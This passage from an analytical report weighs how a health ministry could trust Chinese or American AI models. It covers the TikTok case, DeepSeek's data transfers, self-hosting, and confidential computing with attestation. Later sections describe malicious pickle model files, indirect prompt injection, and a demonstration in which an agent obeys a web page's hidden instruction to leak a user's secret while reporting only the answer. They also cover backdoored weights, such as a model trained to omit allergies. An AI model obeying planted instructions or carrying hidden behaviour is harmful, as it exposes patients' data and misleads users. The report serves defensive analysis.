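Six weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), with no justice dissenting. It relied only on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China, and did not decide whether fear of manipulation would also have justified the law. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law may burden speech if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government did not have to choose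 the mildest measure that would work. The justices could therefore uphold the law without deciding whether Oracle's checks would have been adequate, and neither ruling is evidence that the checks would have failed.

Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute, supported the challenge in the appeals court. TikTok users who joined the case argued that the government could have required more disclosure or stopped the app from collecting location and contact data. The appeals judges replied that disclosure would not remedy covert manipulation, and that the government was worried about more than location and contact data.

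Justice Neil Gorsuch was the most sympathetic to the critics. He agreed with the outcome but had "serious reservations" about the court's view that the law was neutral towards the content of speech. He was glad that the court had not endorsed the argument about manipulation, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He also doubted whether the law would achieve its purpose, since a determined adversary might turn to another app.

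But Gorsuch also saw a problem with monitoring, because the government might have to watch the flow of Americans' data itself to make sure none was leaving illegally. The appeals judges similarly thought that a government power to suspend TikTok would raise its own free-speech questions. Thorough checks on a communications service can give the government that runs them considerable power over its own citizens.

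### The joint venture

President Trump delayed enforcement of the law on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and extended the deadline several times. A year later ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture. *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (Schulze, 2026) reports that Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each took 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to hold another 30.1 per cent, according to an internal memo that TechInformed describes.

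The venture's announcement, published by Silver Lake, says it will retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, in Oracle's American cloud. It will also review the source code, with Oracle's help. ITWeb adds that outside experts will audit and certify its privacy and security programme. Most of this was already in the 2022 draft:

| | Draft agreement, 2022 | Joint venture, 2026 |
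|---|---|---|
| Owner | ByteDance | ByteDance 19.9%, other investors the rest |
| Americans' data | In Oracle's US cloud, with exceptions | In Oracle's US cloud |
| Recommendation algorithm | The American unit trains and runs it in Oracle's cloud | The venture retrains and runs it in Oracle's cloud |
| Source-code review | Oracle, with a second inspector | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Outside checks | A monitor and two auditors | Audit and certification |

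Fortune (2026) wrote that the deal looked a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years before, and that ByteDance would still earn meaningful revenue from it.

The timing suggests that the technical measures became acceptable only once control of TikTok's US service had changed. Oracle was still the main inspector, and nobody had announced a new way of detecting a disguised data transfer. The main difference was that a company with mostly non-Chinese owners would now run the service. Its managers would have less reason to obey an order from Beijing, so the US government could trust them more and depend less on detecting violations.

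However, the government had changed too. The law lets the president decide whether a sale is good enough, and Trump had spent a year looking for a way to keep the app running. We cannot know whether the officials who rejected the draft in 2023 would have accepted the joint venture.

The algorithm would probably have raised questions. The law requires a sale to rule out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" with the former owner. Courthouse News' *White House says Oracle will manage TikTok security for US users* (2025) reported that, under the proposed deal, Oracle would oversee a copy of the algorithm licensed from ByteDance. Trump nevertheless signed an order declaring the proposal a qualified sale.

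Retraining the algorithm should reduce ByteDance's influence, but the announcement does not make clear whether the venture will start from scratch or adjust what ByteDance had already trained. If it adjusts the existing weights, some hidden behaviour might survive, as it might in a retrained language model. Retraining also would not stop an employee from promoting a video by hand, so users must rely on the venture's new management to prevent that.

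They must also rely on Oracle, which stores the data, helps inspect the code and owns 15 per cent of the business. Oracle would therefore lose money if its findings led to a suspension. Senator Ed Markey complained in a letter to Oracle that little was known about its exact role and that the company had refused to brief his staff. Britain's Oversight Board at least published its findings on Huawei for several years.

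### Does legal control defeat technical checks?

The United States argued that checks could not make the products safe while the companies remained under a foreign government's control. It reasoned that the government could secretly order a company to cooperate, and the company would have to obey. The company could then use its continuing access to customers' data or computers to carry out the order, and outsiders could not distinguish this from normal business.

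The argument is strong when all these conditions hold. Kaspersky sent new instructions to its customers' computers every day, and ByteDance would have kept writing TikTok's code. Simkins objected that officials were treating China's hostility as proof that the agreement would fail. He said they should have assumed the hostility and asked how China could act on it. That is the right question, but he only partly answered it for the promotion of videos.

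The argument is much weaker where the company has no continuing access. If the health ministry runs Kimi K3 on machines with no outside connection, Moonshot cannot alter the ministry's copy or obtain patient records from it, even if a Chinese official orders it to next year. An order given before Moonshot released the weights could still affect that copy. If the ministry uses Moonshot's online service instead, its position is closer to that of TikTok's users.

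The standard of proof is harder to defend. The Commerce Department rejected Kaspersky's data protection measures partly because none was "completely effective". Hardly any supplier could pass that test, because other companies' antivirus software also needs deep access to the computer and frequent updates, and every company is subject to some government's orders. The department had already classed Kaspersky as a risk because of its nationality, so it is difficult to see what the company could have offered, short of giving up control of the product.

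Such strictness may still be reasonable when a product is easy to replace. Americans had plenty of other antivirus programs, and a mistake about Kaspersky could have done serious harm. The officials who dealt with TikTok were less strict. Newman accepted that minor breaches occur under any security agreement, but argued that TikTok's risks were too large and too difficult to monitor. Britain was similarly flexible about Huawei's fibre equipment, for which it had few alternatives. Governments seem to accept weaker assurance when a ban would hurt them more.

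The Kaspersky standard rules out both Claude and Kimi, so it would not help the health ministry choose a model. The ministry would do better to compare how much harm each government could do through each product and how quickly anyone would notice.

A single health ministry could not copy the solution for TikTok either. The United States could press for a sale because ByteDance stood to lose 170 million users, but a ministry cannot make Moonshot or Anthropic change owners. If the model is open-weight, the ministry can at least run it itself.

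## Does running the model on one's own computers stop data collection?

Running Kimi K3 on the ministry's own computers keeps patient records away from Moonshot, as long as nothing on those computers sends the records out. The model's weights cannot send data by themselves, but the software that runs the model can, and so can any tools the ministry connects to it.

### Where a patient record goes

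Suppose a doctor at a clinic pastes a patient's record into a chat window and asks for a summary.

If Moonshot hosts the model, the doctor's app or browser encrypts the record and sends it over the internet to Moonshot's server. The clinic's internet company can see the message's destination and approximate length but cannot read it. The server decrypts the record so that the model can process it. Moonshot can then read the record, store it, train later models on it or pass it to another company, and the doctor sees only the summary. The provider's privacy policy may describe some of this. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's policy says the company stores users' data in China.

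If Microsoft hosts the model, the record goes to Microsoft's computers instead. By default, it also passes through filters for harmful content such as violence or hate speech. Microsoft says its platform has "no runtime connections to the model providers", so the developer of a Chinese model should receive nothing. For Claude, however, Microsoft refers customers to Anthropic's terms on data processing, and the ministry would have to read those to learn what Anthropic may receive. In either case, unless Microsoft used confidential computing to prevent it, Microsoft could read the record, and the ministry would be exposing its records to an American company instead of a Chinese one.

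If the ministry hosts the model, the record travels over the ministry's network to its own server. The software may save the record in logs and backups, which the ministry's administrators can read. A careless or dishonest administrator could still leak the record, but hospitals already run that risk with their records systems.

### What studying DeepSeek's app revealed

Users of a hosted service can check how the record leaves their device by examining the provider's app. NowSecure (2025), a company that sells security tests for mobile apps, examined DeepSeek's iPhone app when it was at the top of Apple's download chart. It ran the app on real phones and recorded the network traffic. It also took the program apart and attached a tool to the running app to log what the app encrypted and with which key.

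The app sent some registration and device data without encryption, so anyone along the route could read or alter it. Apple's system normally prevents this, but DeepSeek had switched the protection off for the whole app. Elsewhere the app used an obsolete cipher, with the key written into the program. It also sent device information to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. The chats went to DeepSeek over an encrypted connection, judging by the addresses NowSecure listed.

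Device information can be sensitive even without the chats. NowSecure gives the example of two people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student, while the other is using a new iPad on the network reserved for American emergency services. A spy would be much more interested in the second person. NowSecure adds that many other apps collect similar data.

The analysts found it harder to tell where the data ended up. One Volcengine address led to a machine in the United States, on an American telecoms company's network. A company might use a local server to speed up its service, comply with the law or hide the data's final destination, and the traffic looks the same in each case. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was merely using ByteDance's cloud service or sharing the data more widely.

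South Korea's privacy regulator learned more because it could question the company. It sent written questions to DeepSeek's headquarters in January 2025, reviewed the company's policies and set up a test environment to analyse the traffic, according to The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. DeepSeek also supplied documents about its data transfers abroad.

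The regulator announced in April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers. One of the Chinese companies, Volcano, which runs Volcengine, received the text of users' prompts and device information. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) gives the regulator's estimate that this affected about 1.5 million users in a month. The service had about 50,000 users a day, so the estimate looks like 50,000 multiplied by 30. That would count a daily user 30 times, so the number of separate people was probably much lower.

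DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers to Volcano. It said it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience, and that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations. The regulator replied that these purposes did not require whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) adds that DeepSeek had let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and had dealt with several security flaws that foreign media had reported.

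The regulator had also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts that Volcano already held, but it allowed the app to return to Korean app stores on 28 April before confirming the deletion. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* quotes an official as saying that the deletion "has not yet been verified", because the regulator was still waiting for the relevant material.

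Traffic analysis can show that a phone sent a prompt, when, and to which address, but not what happens after the prompt reaches the first server. If someone then copies the prompt or forwards it to another company, nothing further passes through the phone. Moonshot's customers, for example, could not have discovered the alleged forwarding to Claude by watching their own connections. Even an inspector with full access to Volcano's computers could confirm only that certain files were gone, and someone might have copied them first.

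In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives said that DeepSeek sent American users' information directly to the Chinese Communist Party, through infrastructure connected to the state-owned company China Mobile. Such a connection would show that China Mobile was in a position to collect data, but not that the party received any.

A self-hosted model is much easier to monitor. The ministry's server has no reason to contact the internet when it summarises a record, so any attempt to do so is suspicious, whatever the message contains. By contrast, TikTok makes legitimate transfers, which American officials complained they could not tell from malicious ones.

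### What could send data out of the ministry's server

A file that contains only weights is data, like a photograph, and does nothing until a program reads it. Microsoft says models "don't have any magic powers" to break out of the virtual machine that runs them. However, a downloaded model often comes with code that the computer will run.

The file format itself can be a danger. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Verma and Patel, describes formats that can hold instructions as well as numbers, including Python's "pickle" and older files from the PyTorch software library. The computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can take control of the server before anyone uses the model. The paper cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models, or about one in 2,500, on Hugging Face, the main website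 for sharing models. A ministry downloading a famous model from its official page would face a smaller risk than someone trying obscure ones.

Some developers package a model together with the software that runs it, and an attacker could add a script that steals passwords as soon as the package starts. The ministry also needs inference software, the general-purpose programs that run models, and these programs rely on many smaller components written by other people. In 2022 attackers published a malicious component under the same name as one that PyTorch used. It collected information about the computers that installed it and sent data out. Each update to the model or its software could also introduce malicious code.

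The ministry can remove much of the danger by choosing a safer file format. The safetensors format stores only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, so loading the file does not run any code. Some models also need extra code from the provider, but that is ordinary software that the ministry's programmers can read.

The ministry should also check that it has the files it meant to download. A provider can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it with a secret key. The ministry then recalculates the hash and checks the signature. This would expose tampering by the download site or by anyone who intercepted the files, but not by the provider, which could sign a malicious file too. Verma and Patel say that developers rarely sign their models, and recommend fixing the exact version of every component so that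 a new version cannot be installed unnoticed.

Even if these checks fail, a firewall can protect the records by blocking every connection from the model's server to the internet. Malicious code might still damage the server or give false answers, but it could not send records to anyone outside. This protection can fail if an administrator misconfigures the firewall or an intruder changes its settings.

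An isolated machine has no route to the internet. Staff check updates on a separate computer, then bring them in on a drive, and copy nothing from the isolated machine onto that drive. Complete isolation would suit a research team in one room better than a ministry with clinics all over the country. The ministry would need a private network between the clinics and the server, and the clinics' computers may well be online. The program that displays the model's replies should therefore treat them as plain text, so that nothing in a reply can make a clinic's computer contact an outside address.

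### When the model can use tools

The ministry also wants help maintaining hospital software, and for that it would probably use an agent, a model connected to tools that let it do things like run commands, search the web or send messages. The model still produces only text, but a surrounding program reads the text, carries out any tool requests and returns the results to the model, so the model can now cause a network connection to open.

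Agents are hard to isolate because many need network connections to be useful. A programming agent may have to download components, consult documentation and report bugs to a software project's maintainers. Each request includes information the agent chooses, such as search terms or the text of a message. If the agent has read a patient's record, a request to a permitted address could contain part of it. The firewall would record only that an approved program had contacted an approved service.

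This could happen even if the provider were honest. An agent might paste too much into a bug report by mistake. Outsiders can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email, document or website that the model will read. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* calls this an indirect prompt attack. Just Security reports that Chinese models have been especially vulnerable to such attacks.

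An allow-list reduces the danger by letting an agent contact only the destinations it names. It protects records better if it also limits what the agent may do at each one, because permission to post on a public website is much riskier than permission to download from it. Better still, the ministry can shorten the list by keeping its own copies of the components and documentation the agent needs.

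Logging helps staff discover a leak and work out what was lost, though usually after the data has gone. The surrounding program should record every request where the agent cannot change the record. Examining the logs is a lot of work. Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.6* (2026), the catalogue page for an earlier Moonshot model, advertises up to 300 agents taking 4,000 coordinated steps. The ministry's staff could not read all of that, so they would need software, probably including other models, to pick out suspicious entries.

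Separation of duties seems to me the most useful of these controls because it does not depend on anyone recognising a leak. The ministry would divide the work so that no agent had both patient records and a way to contact outsiders. The agent that summarises records would have no outside connection, while the programming agent would work with invented patient records. A person would approve anything that passed between them, and the staff who run the agents would not be able to change the allow-list. However, some bugs appear only with real records, so the programming agent may be unable to fix them.

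### What self-hosting costs

Using a self-hosted model on an isolated machine to summarise records and answer clinics' questions therefore largely settles claim 1, that the provider does not keep or pass on what users enter. The ministry can verify this by inspecting its own network, without relying on Moonshot's word.

The hardware is expensive, as high-end AI chips have typically sold for tens of thousands of dollars each. Recent ones hold roughly 140 to 290 gigabytes, so Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fill 10 to 20 chips, not counting memory for users' text or spare chips. Kimi K2.6, with 1 trillion weights, would need four to eight. A much smaller model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, would fit on one but would do difficult work less well.

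The ministry would also have to give up Claude, and it would need staff to keep the servers running, check updates and read logs. If it maintained the servers badly, they could be less secure than a well-run foreign service, especially against criminals, who may be a more immediate threat to hospital records than Moonshot is.

### Do hosting companies test the models?

A ministry that cannot afford this might pay a cloud company to run an open-weight model. Such companies may have tested very little, according to Just Security, so the ministry could be wrong to assume that the company has checked the model. Just Security says Microsoft is the only major host that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, and that Amazon and Google have never made a similar claim.

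In January 2025, Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* said DeepSeek-R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft later explained that it scans its most prominent models for malware, known software flaws, signs of tampering, and backdoors such as hidden code or network calls, and that experts had also examined R1's source code. It acknowledged that no scan can detect all malicious action, and told customers to base their trust above all on their own view of the provider.

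Microsoft now claims to have evaluated only the models it sells directly. These include some Chinese open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.6 and the model described in Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), while others are offered through another company, Fireworks AI. Just Security is therefore too broad when it counts Chinese open-weight models as unevaluated.

| Model | How Microsoft offers it | Has Microsoft evaluated it? |
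|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sold directly | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | Through Fireworks AI | No |
| Claude | As a partner's model | No |

By this measure Microsoft has checked a Chinese model that the ministry might use and has not checked the American one. But customers learn little from a "yes". Under safety evaluations, the page for Kimi K2.6 states only that the provider has not supplied the information. The tools Microsoft offers customers for their own evaluations check for hateful, sexual or violent content, copyrighted material and vulnerability to jailbreaks, and they work best in English.

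Just Security's objection is therefore a good one, but it matters much more for claim 3, that the model contains no planted behaviour, than for claim 1. A host can stop records from reaching Moonshot by controlling its own network, even if it has never tested how the model behaves.

Moving the model to the ministry's own machines does not help with claim 3 either. NowSecure recommended self-hosting to avoid the DeepSeek app, but warned that the model's built-in censorship would remain. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise distinguishes malware in a model's files, which ordinary security scans can look for, from behaviour trained into the weights. An offline model could still leave an allergy out of a patient's summary. It could also write insecure code. If the ministry installed that code on hospital computers that are online, an attacker could use the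 flaw to steal the records that the isolated machine had protected.

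## What do confidential computing and remote attestation prove?

A ministry that cannot afford to host a large model may still be able to use one hosted by a company without letting that company see its patient records. With confidential computing, the host's own chips can hide the records from the people who run the machine.

Cloud companies already encrypt data on their disks and networks, but a processor ordinarily works on unencrypted data, and whoever runs the machine can read its memory. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says this has discouraged customers from moving sensitive work to the cloud. Confidential computing runs the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Before sending anything, the ministry can use remote attestation to check that a genuine TEE is running the expected software.

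The ministry needs to inspect the software as well as hide its memory from the operator, because software with hidden memory could still forward every record to the operator. Inspection alone achieves little if the operator can read the memory.

### How the chips hide data

A cloud company usually divides each computer into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers for different customers. The program that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Both companies have published source code for important parts of these systems, according to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024).

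Large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. Nvidia's H100 chip has a confidential mode. In this mode, the protected virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU, and the GPU blocks outside attempts to read its memory.

### One session, step by step

*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open design for a private AI service, with a prototype that uses an Intel TDX processor and one H100. If a clinic sent a patient's record to such a machine, the session would go like this:

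1. The machine measures its software as it starts. It loads the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the model, and combines a hash of each into a single value, the measurement: `M_new = H(M_old, H(component))`. Here H is the hash function and M starts at a fixed value. The final M depends on every component and on their order. Each component enters the calculation before it runs, so a malicious one cannot remove its own trace.
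2. The software generates two keys inside the TEE. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the machine, but decrypting it takes the private key, which never leaves the TEE.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, a fresh random number and the public key. The chip's maker certifies the signing key.
4. The clinic's computer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the report is fresh, that the measurement has the expected value, and that the public key it received is the one in the report.
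5. If every check succeeds, the clinic's computer encrypts the record so that only that machine can decrypt it. The machine runs the model, encrypts the summary, sends it back and erases the record.

The prototype adds Intel's verification service as an intermediary in steps 3 and 4. The service supplies the random number, examines the evidence from both the processor and the GPU, and issues one signed token that expires after five minutes.

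Each check prevents a different attack. If the clinic did not check the public key, someone intercepting the connection could pass on a genuine report with a different key and read the record. If it did not check freshness, the operator could present a report from before it changed the software. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp did not guarantee freshness, and rated the flaw as high severity.

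The measurement is useful only if the ministry knows what value to expect. Ideally, its staff would compile the published source code themselves and calculate the value from the resulting binary. British inspectors struggled to establish this link between source code and binary, known as binary equivalence, for Huawei's equipment. Attestation has the advantage of also showing which binary is running. If the provider publishes only the expected value, the ministry can confirm that the machine runs the software the provider intended, but not what that software does.

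The ministry also has to decide which chips to accept. The *OpenPcc* prototype accepts chips whose security software is out of date, which would be unwise for patient records. The model's weights are usually too large to include in the chip's initial measurement of the software. The measured software therefore has to hash the weights as it loads them and report the result, and the ministry has to read that software to confirm that it does so.

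### How much does it slow the model down?

The slowdown is small for a model that fits on one GPU. *OpenPcc* tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, with and without the protections. The protections made the median wait for the first token (a word or piece of a word) 6.73 per cent longer, and the model produced the rest of the answer 3.78 per cent more slowly. The wait grew by as much as 28.9 per cent for the shortest prompts, because fixed delays made up more of the total when the model had little work to do. Obtaining an attestation took about two seconds, but one attestation would cover all the requests from the clinic's computer over the next few minutes.

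Kimi K3 would need many chips constantly exchanging data under the same protection, so the overhead could be quite different. Models this large can at least run with this protection. The Next Web (2026) reports that Apple's rebuilt Siri uses a model with 1.2 trillion weights, which Apple runs on Nvidia chips in confidential mode in Google's cloud.

Purely mathematical methods would avoid relying on the chip. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, lets a computer process data without decrypting it. But one such system for language models produces about 0.2 tokens per second, according to *OpenPcc*, while people read about five tokens per second.

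### What Apple, Google and Meta let outsiders inspect

Apple's Private Cloud Compute service handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in 2024, explains that the company records the measurement of every release in a public log and cannot remove entries unnoticed. An iPhone sends data only to machines whose measurements match the log. Apple also publishes the binaries and some of the security-critical source code, and its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running the server software on a Mac. Outsiders can therefore study everything the servers run, but they cannot rebuild all of it from source.

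Apple may take up to 90 days to publish a binary after logging it, so a phone could send data to software that no outsider has inspected. Apple could not later deny having used that software, which should deter it from logging anything malicious, but outsiders would discover malicious software only after it had received the data.

The design also makes it hard to target one person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and the phone encrypts each request so that only a few machines can read it. An attacker who broke into one machine would get a small, roughly random share of the requests.

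Apple at first made the chips for Private Cloud Compute as well as running the service. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that attestation will rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak data if tampered with. A root of trust is a key or component that every later check assumes is trustworthy. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google also built open-source software for the host machines. Apple was still phasing in the protections that summer, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

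Google's own service, Private AI Compute, runs its Gemini models for phone users and shows outsiders less. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes hashes of the binaries and plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. Google also paid the security firm NCC Group to review the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues' *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025) describes 100 person-days of work that did not cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD platform.

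The reviewers found that the phone relies on a key that Google's internal systems let only approved servers use, rather than examining the chip's report itself. A rogue administrator should be unable to get at the data, but the reviewers said the company could still get at it if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They considered this unavoidable because Google also designs the AI chips. Protection from rogue staff is valuable for most phone users. A foreign health ministry is more worried about a government order to the whole company, and the system offers much less protection against that.

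Meta's Private Processing provides AI features such as message summaries in WhatsApp. According to Meta (2025), the phone compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party, which PPC Land identifies as Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in the system, eight of high severity, and CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta addressed them all before release. Several were unrelated to the chips. For example, Trail of Bits noted that the servers loaded models from unsafe pickle files and that outsiders could not reproduce the software images. According to CyberInsider, NCC Group later reviewed the system and still considered its transparency incomplete.

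| Service | Public record of releases | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Log of measurements | All binaries within 90 days, and some source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | Ledger of hashes | One open-source component and a summary of an audit |
| Meta Private Processing | Log kept by Cloudflare | Audit reports, but not all the binaries |

These services are for phone users, so they would not solve the ministry's problem. Anthropic outlined a confidential service in 2025, but *OpenPcc* notes that it published neither binaries nor source code. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 would also defeat much of the service's purpose. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an alternative, a system that looks for misuse across several requests without keeping the customer's prompts. The system would send OpenAI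 only a narrowly defined warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

With an open-weight model, the ministry can do better by renting a confidential machine and installing the model itself. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that Google's cloud customers can rent such machines with Nvidia GPUs, and released open-source software for encrypting prompts to them. In one of Google's confidential products, customers can also have Intel verify the attestation instead of Google. Because the ministry would choose and build the software, it would know which measurement to expect. It would get most of the privacy of self-hosting without buying the hardware.

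### Connecting an audit to the model that answers

Attestation can also address the risk that a provider passes an ordinary audit with one model and then serves another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which each answer comes from a model whose hash matches that of the model the auditor tested.

The design also works when neither side will show its material to the other. A provider like Anthropic will not hand over its weights, and an auditor does not want to reveal its questions in case the provider trains the model to pass. Both therefore encrypt their material and send it to a TEE running public software that each has checked. The TEE hashes the model, the test program and the questions, runs the test and releases only the overall result. It then publishes a signed statement that links the result to the hashes.

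The service that answers users also runs in a TEE. It looks up the statement, hashes the weights it receives and stops if they differ from the audited ones. It can sign each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. If a summary turned out to be dangerous, the clinic could prove to a regulator which audited model had written it.

The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Amazon's TEEs, called Nitro Enclaves, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents, about 48 times as much. The lack of a GPU multiplied the cost by 21.7, and the enclave roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with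 a confidential mode to reduce the total to about five times the cost on an ordinary GPU. Judging by the later *OpenPcc* measurements, even that estimate was probably too high.

They also had to compress the model by storing each weight less precisely. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly. The uncompressed model on a GPU answered 58.9 per cent correctly, partly because it could also take in more text. The design allows a provider to audit a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. That seems too lenient if the concern is planted behaviour, because the two versions do not always give the same answers and a backdoor might work only in the full model.

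A group of small countries could use such a system to test Claude with secret medical questions, without Anthropic releasing the weights. Anthropic would have to agree to take part, and the result would be only as informative as the questions.

### When data has to leave

A TEE can keep a patient's record inside while the model summarises it, but the ministry's programming agent has to contact outside services. Providers also want some information about misuse and faults. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a rule for both cases, called "confine or declare". The user's data, and anything derived from it, stays in the TEE unless the software first records exactly what it will send, to whom and why.

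Their system, CORDE, stores these declarations in a ledger that runs in a separate TEE. The software sends the data only after the ledger confirms it has saved the declaration. The ledger numbers each user's declarations and signs the latest number, so a user who retrieves them can tell whether any are missing. The user also checks in advance which ledger the software uses, because otherwise the provider could record the transfers in one ledger and show the user another.

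In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret, asked it not to share the secret with outside services, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to put the secret into a web address and open that address. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours, but the declaration showed the full address, including the secret. The provider then had a second agent investigate inside the TEE, and it identified the web page as the cause without revealing the secret to the provider's staff.

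On a set of 723 tasks with many calls to outside services, CORDE took 0.44 per cent longer than the same confidential service without declarations. Shiina and colleagues recorded 13,402 requests as they arrived at the outside services and found a matching declaration for every one. The agent completed 13 per cent of the tasks, but it did equally badly without CORDE.

CORDE would not have stopped the leak, and somebody has to read the declarations to discover a leak. But it would have helped the American officials who worried about TikTok's data transfers, because they could have read exactly what each transfer contained. It would be less useful against deliberate concealment. A provider could hide a patient's diagnosis in the wording of a harmless-looking search, and the declaration would accurately record the search. The design assumes that providers will avoid such tricks because the evidence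 would remain on record, which is reasonable for a company protecting its reputation but doubtful for one under secret orders from its government.

### Which of the five claims does attestation settle?

Attestation can give strong evidence that the provider does not keep or pass on data (claim 1) and that it answers with the promised model (claim 2), if outsiders can inspect the code. They need to confirm that the software sends nothing out, erases each record and checks the weights. If Moonshot had run its service this way, its customers could have ruled out the forwarding to Claude that Anthropic alleges. The evidence also depends on sound chips and honest chipmakers.

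The ministry should run the checks with its own software. An iPhone checks Apple's servers using software that Apple wrote and could change in an update. This matters less to people who already trust Apple with their phones than it would to a ministry trying to avoid trusting its provider.

Attestation is useful for claim 4, that updates will not change anything, because each new version of the software or weights has a new hash. The ministry's computers could block a new version until staff had approved it, so Anthropic could not have added a filter to an attested Fable 5 unnoticed. Anthropic could still have withdrawn the old version, and the ministry would then have had to accept the new one or stop using the model.

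Attestation provides no assurance of continued supply (claim 5). The host can switch off a TEE like any other computer, and the American order of June 2026 would have stopped an attested service just as quickly.

Attestation also cannot establish claim 3, that the model contains no planted behaviour. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes the same distinction for a funding agency that uses AI to score applications. Attestation can show an applicant that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the application as submitted, but not that the score was fair.

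In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's messages for harmful content, inside a TEE. They altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the agent's reply in 210 trials, and the checks detected every change. But the guardrail missed 46 per cent of the unsafe content in their test. Users could therefore be certain that the guardrail had run, but not that the reply was safe.

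Suppose a provider has trained a model to leave penicillin allergies out of summaries for one hospital. A doctor there uses an attested service to summarize a patient's record. The chip is genuine, the attestation report is fresh, the software matches the published code, and the weights have the expected hash. Nobody else can read the record. The summary still omits the patient's allergy because the attested weights contain the backdoor.

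The hash is more informative for Kimi than for Claude. If researchers find a backdoor in Kimi's published weights, the ministry can use the hash to check whether its service runs the same file. Outsiders cannot examine Claude's weights, so the ministry can learn from a matching hash only that the model has not changed since the last check, unless an auditor has tested the weights in a system like that of Schnabl and colleagues.

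## Who must still be trusted when a computer attests to itself?

A ministry that relies on attestation no longer has to take the provider's word about its software, but it does have to rely on a chip's signature. That signature protects patient records only if several things are true:

- The chip maker is honest. It designs the TEE and certifies the keys that sign attestation reports.
- Nobody has copied the signing keys. Anyone with a copy could sign a false report that looked genuine.
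- The firmware, the built-in software that sets up the chip's protections, has no serious flaws.
- Nobody has tampered with the machine.
- The reference values are correct. Whoever supplies the expected measurement can make the clinic's computer accept bad software.

With Amazon's TEEs, Amazon is responsible for most of this list. When Jin and colleagues used them to prove that a guardrail had run, they had to trust Amazon, which also ran the machine, to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. With Intel's TDX, the certificates lead back to Intel, no matter who runs the machine.

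### Attacks through the memory

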